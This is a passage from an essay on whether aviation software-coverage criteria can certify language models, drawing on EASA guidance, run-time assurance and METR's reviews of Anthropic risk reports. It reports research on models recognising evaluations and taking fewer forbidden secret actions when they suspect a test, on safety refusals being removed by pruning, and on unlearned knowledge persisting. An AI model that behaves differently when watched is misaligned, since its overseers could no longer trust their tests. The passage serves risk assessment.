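Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models then recovered most of their original accuracy on other facts, which nobody could have guessed from the first group, so the information must still have been in the weights. The fact that retraining could restore an ability may not matter for a frozen model, since nobody retrains it in flight. But the rule for deactivated code requires evidence that the code can't run by accident, and a developer who can't find where the information is stored will struggle to show that no unusual prompt could bring it out.

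In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested autoencoder features as a potentially more precise switch, using questions about dangerous biology. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, but setting them to negative values removed some knowledge with few side effects. When the researchers used many features to remove several topics at once, the side effects were similar to those of an existing unlearning method, or worse. If turning off a feature leaves the knowledge in place, the feature is not much like a function in a program.

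Pruning can also remove weights that a model needs for safety. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identified a group of about 3% of a model's weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests. Removing them made the model much less safe but hardly changed its performance on ordinary tasks. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks might have judged these weights unnecessary.

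The most promising results come from never teaching the model the unwanted ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology before training, and the resulting models resisted a substantial amount of later training on that subject. But the developer must know in advance what to leave out, while coverage is supposed to reveal functions nobody thought of. A manufacturer that buys a finished model also can't change its original training data.

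The remaining option is a filter around the model, which can block a function without removing it. This might satisfy RU-03 if the developer could show that the filter always works. The evidence would then be about the filter and would have little to do with the model's internal coverage.

### A model that stays the same

An operator who has a language model's weights can easily freeze them. The developer would also have to freeze the standing instructions that come before each request, the settings that control random choices, and any documents or tools the model can use, because all of these affect its answers.

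Many customers use a model over the internet, and the company that runs the model can replace it. EASA's objective CM-01 requires version control, reproducibility and change control, so an aircraft function could hardly depend on a model that changed without notice. EASA also lists model updates among the things AI systems may be sensitive to.

Under EASA's table of changes, moving an approved model to another airport reopens the objectives for the operating conditions and the data, while giving it a new function reopens nearly all of the objectives. The three objectives for checking that verification is complete, including LM-16 and IMP-12, apply after every kind of change. People give a general-purpose model new functions every day, and each would count as a change of application.

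A frozen model can still behave differently in tests than in use, and so can ordinary software. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. But that software contained logic for choosing between the two modes. If every test had looked like an official one, a coverage report would have shown that the code for normal driving never ran, and an engineer could have read the conditions that led to it.

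A language model can pick up similar clues from the text of a test, and its code would have no separate branch to reveal this. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were less likely to take forbidden secret actions when their reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. Experiments that changed this reasoning suggested that the awareness was partly responsible.

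Evaluation awareness has become a practical concern for people who assess models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's tests for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

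Developers can reduce the problem by testing on real inputs. The proposed third issue of EASA's paper would permit "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to gather data. If nobody acts on its outputs, its mistakes do no harm. A model would be less able to distinguish this from ordinary service because the inputs are the same. Shadow operation would therefore give better evidence for the fifth premise than a higher coverage score on artificial tests. It wouldn't help with situations too rare to occur during the trial.

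### Certifying the system around the model

A manufacturer can avoid most of these difficulties by asking the regulator to approve a narrow system that contains a language model. The system restricts the model's inputs, checks its outputs, and has a conventional fallback. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and ASTM standard F3269 describes how to use it to keep complex aircraft functions within safe limits.

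Imagine an assistant that finds pages in the aircraft's emergency manual. The pilot describes a problem, and the model may answer only with a page number. Conventional code then decides what to display:

```
if (page_exists && applies_to_this_aircraft && !timed_out)
    show_page(page);
else
    show_index();
```

The program displays the approved text of the page, so the pilot never sees a sentence that the model wrote. If the model produces nonsense or takes too long, the program shows the ordinary index. The decision to display the page has three conditions, so MC/DC needs four tests. The page appears in one test, and in each of the other three a single condition prevents it from appearing. An engineer can explain the reason for every condition, so coverage serves its intended purpose here.

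Imagining the model replaced by a program that picks page numbers at random helps show how much the safety argument depends on the model. The pilot would still see only genuine pages for the right aircraft. Any safety claim that still holds after this replacement doesn't rely on the model, so it needs no evidence about the inside of the model. The claim that the pilot sees the *right* page would no longer hold, because a valid page could be wrong for the situation, such as the procedure for an engine fire on the ground when the aircraft is in the air.

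Further checks could help, such as using sensors to exclude ground procedures in flight. The developer then has to decide how serious a wrong page would be in the cases that remain. If the pilot can easily notice the error, the function might be Level D. Otherwise, the developer has to earn some certification credit for the model by testing it on representative requests. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 independent requests without a wrong page would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. This is practical because the job is narrow and a person can judge each answer. For a model with no fixed job, it would be unclear what the 3,000 requests should represent.

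This approach works only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A conventional program can recalculate a take-off speed, but it can't easily decide whether a free-form summary of a weather report has left out something vital. The fallback also has to be safe at any moment. An index is a safe fallback for a pilot with time to read it, but a flight-control system can't stop and offer one. Tighter restrictions also make the general-purpose model less useful. If the pilot could choose only from a menu of 50 problems, a lookup table would work and be much easier to certify.

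EASA is wary of giving too much credit for architecture, but the page finder is a stronger case than most because its checks are conventional code and don't depend on the model. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed third issue allows off-the-shelf language models only with strict limits on how critical the function is and careful evaluation of performance. EASA lets applicants who buy a model rely on the supplier's documentation for several learning objectives, including the limit on how much worse the model could perform in service. If the documentation is inadequate, applicants must satisfy those objectives themselves, which would be difficult when the supplier keeps the training data secret.

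A language model can also be used to write aircraft software without running on the aircraft itself. Engineers then review its code against the requirements, test it and measure MC/DC as they would for code written by a person. Under DO-178C, a development tool needs its own qualification when it replaces or reduces required work and nobody verifies its output, so the model needs no qualification if people verify all its output in the normal way. However, the same model might also write the tests by reading the code. The coverage report would then look perfect but be weak evidence that the code was well tested, for the reasons that made Gay and colleagues suspicious of generated tests.

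### What the laws on frontier models require

General-purpose models outside aviation have their own rules, which apply mainly to the developers of the most powerful models:

| Rule | Main duties concerning tests and risk |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce the risks |
| EU code of practice | Define acceptable levels of risk, carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, and use independent external evaluators in many cases |
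| California SB 53 | Publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these rules sets a criterion for when testing is complete, or a minimum for how much of a model, or of its possible uses, the tests must cover. They do set numerical thresholds for other purposes. For example, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

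The statutes shouldn't be faulted for this, since aviation's coverage criteria come from DO-178C rather than the law itself. The EU's code of practice has a similar role, because developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its provisions include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, which is close to the purpose of structural coverage. But it provides nothing like an unexecuted branch that a tester could use to decide where to look next.

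Much of the code is about how a company organises its work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains developers' commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report compares these duties with good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. Aviation has similar rules, and they matter, but an independent evaluator still needs a criterion to measure the model against.

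### An outside review without a coverage figure

METR's work on Anthropic shows what evaluators do in the meantime. Anthropic's August 2026 report argues from numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. Three of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that harm from misalignment in only some situations is low. The argument's structure is similar to that of the assurance case Holloway and Graydon reconstructed for DO-178C.

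A coverage measure would help most with the claim about misalignment in only some situations. A model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances is like the digit network with the white-square fault. Evaluators can try many circumstances, but they have no agreed way to measure what share of the relevant ones they have covered. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

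Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based this fairly brief review only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

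This kind of judgement is sensible and probably more informative than a neuron coverage score would have been, but it depends heavily on who makes it. A reviewer who finds that a Level A program has 96% MC/DC can refuse it until the developer has dealt with the other 4%. Jurkovic and colleagues could say that the evidence was inadequate, but had no agreed standard for how much more would be enough. Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as models become more capable.

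A second review had more information but still partly disagreed with Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether models could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For the related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even a reader who saw all of it might have reached a different conclusion.

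*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims about losing control of AI. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The claims are too vague to confirm or disprove cleanly, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence, so that scientists can form their own views and companies can eventually agree on technical standards.

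The early history of MC/DC gives some support to this order, because engineers used it before it was required, although they could at least read the code they were testing. Illinois will require independent audits of general-purpose models from 2028, even if researchers have not agreed by then on what auditors should count.
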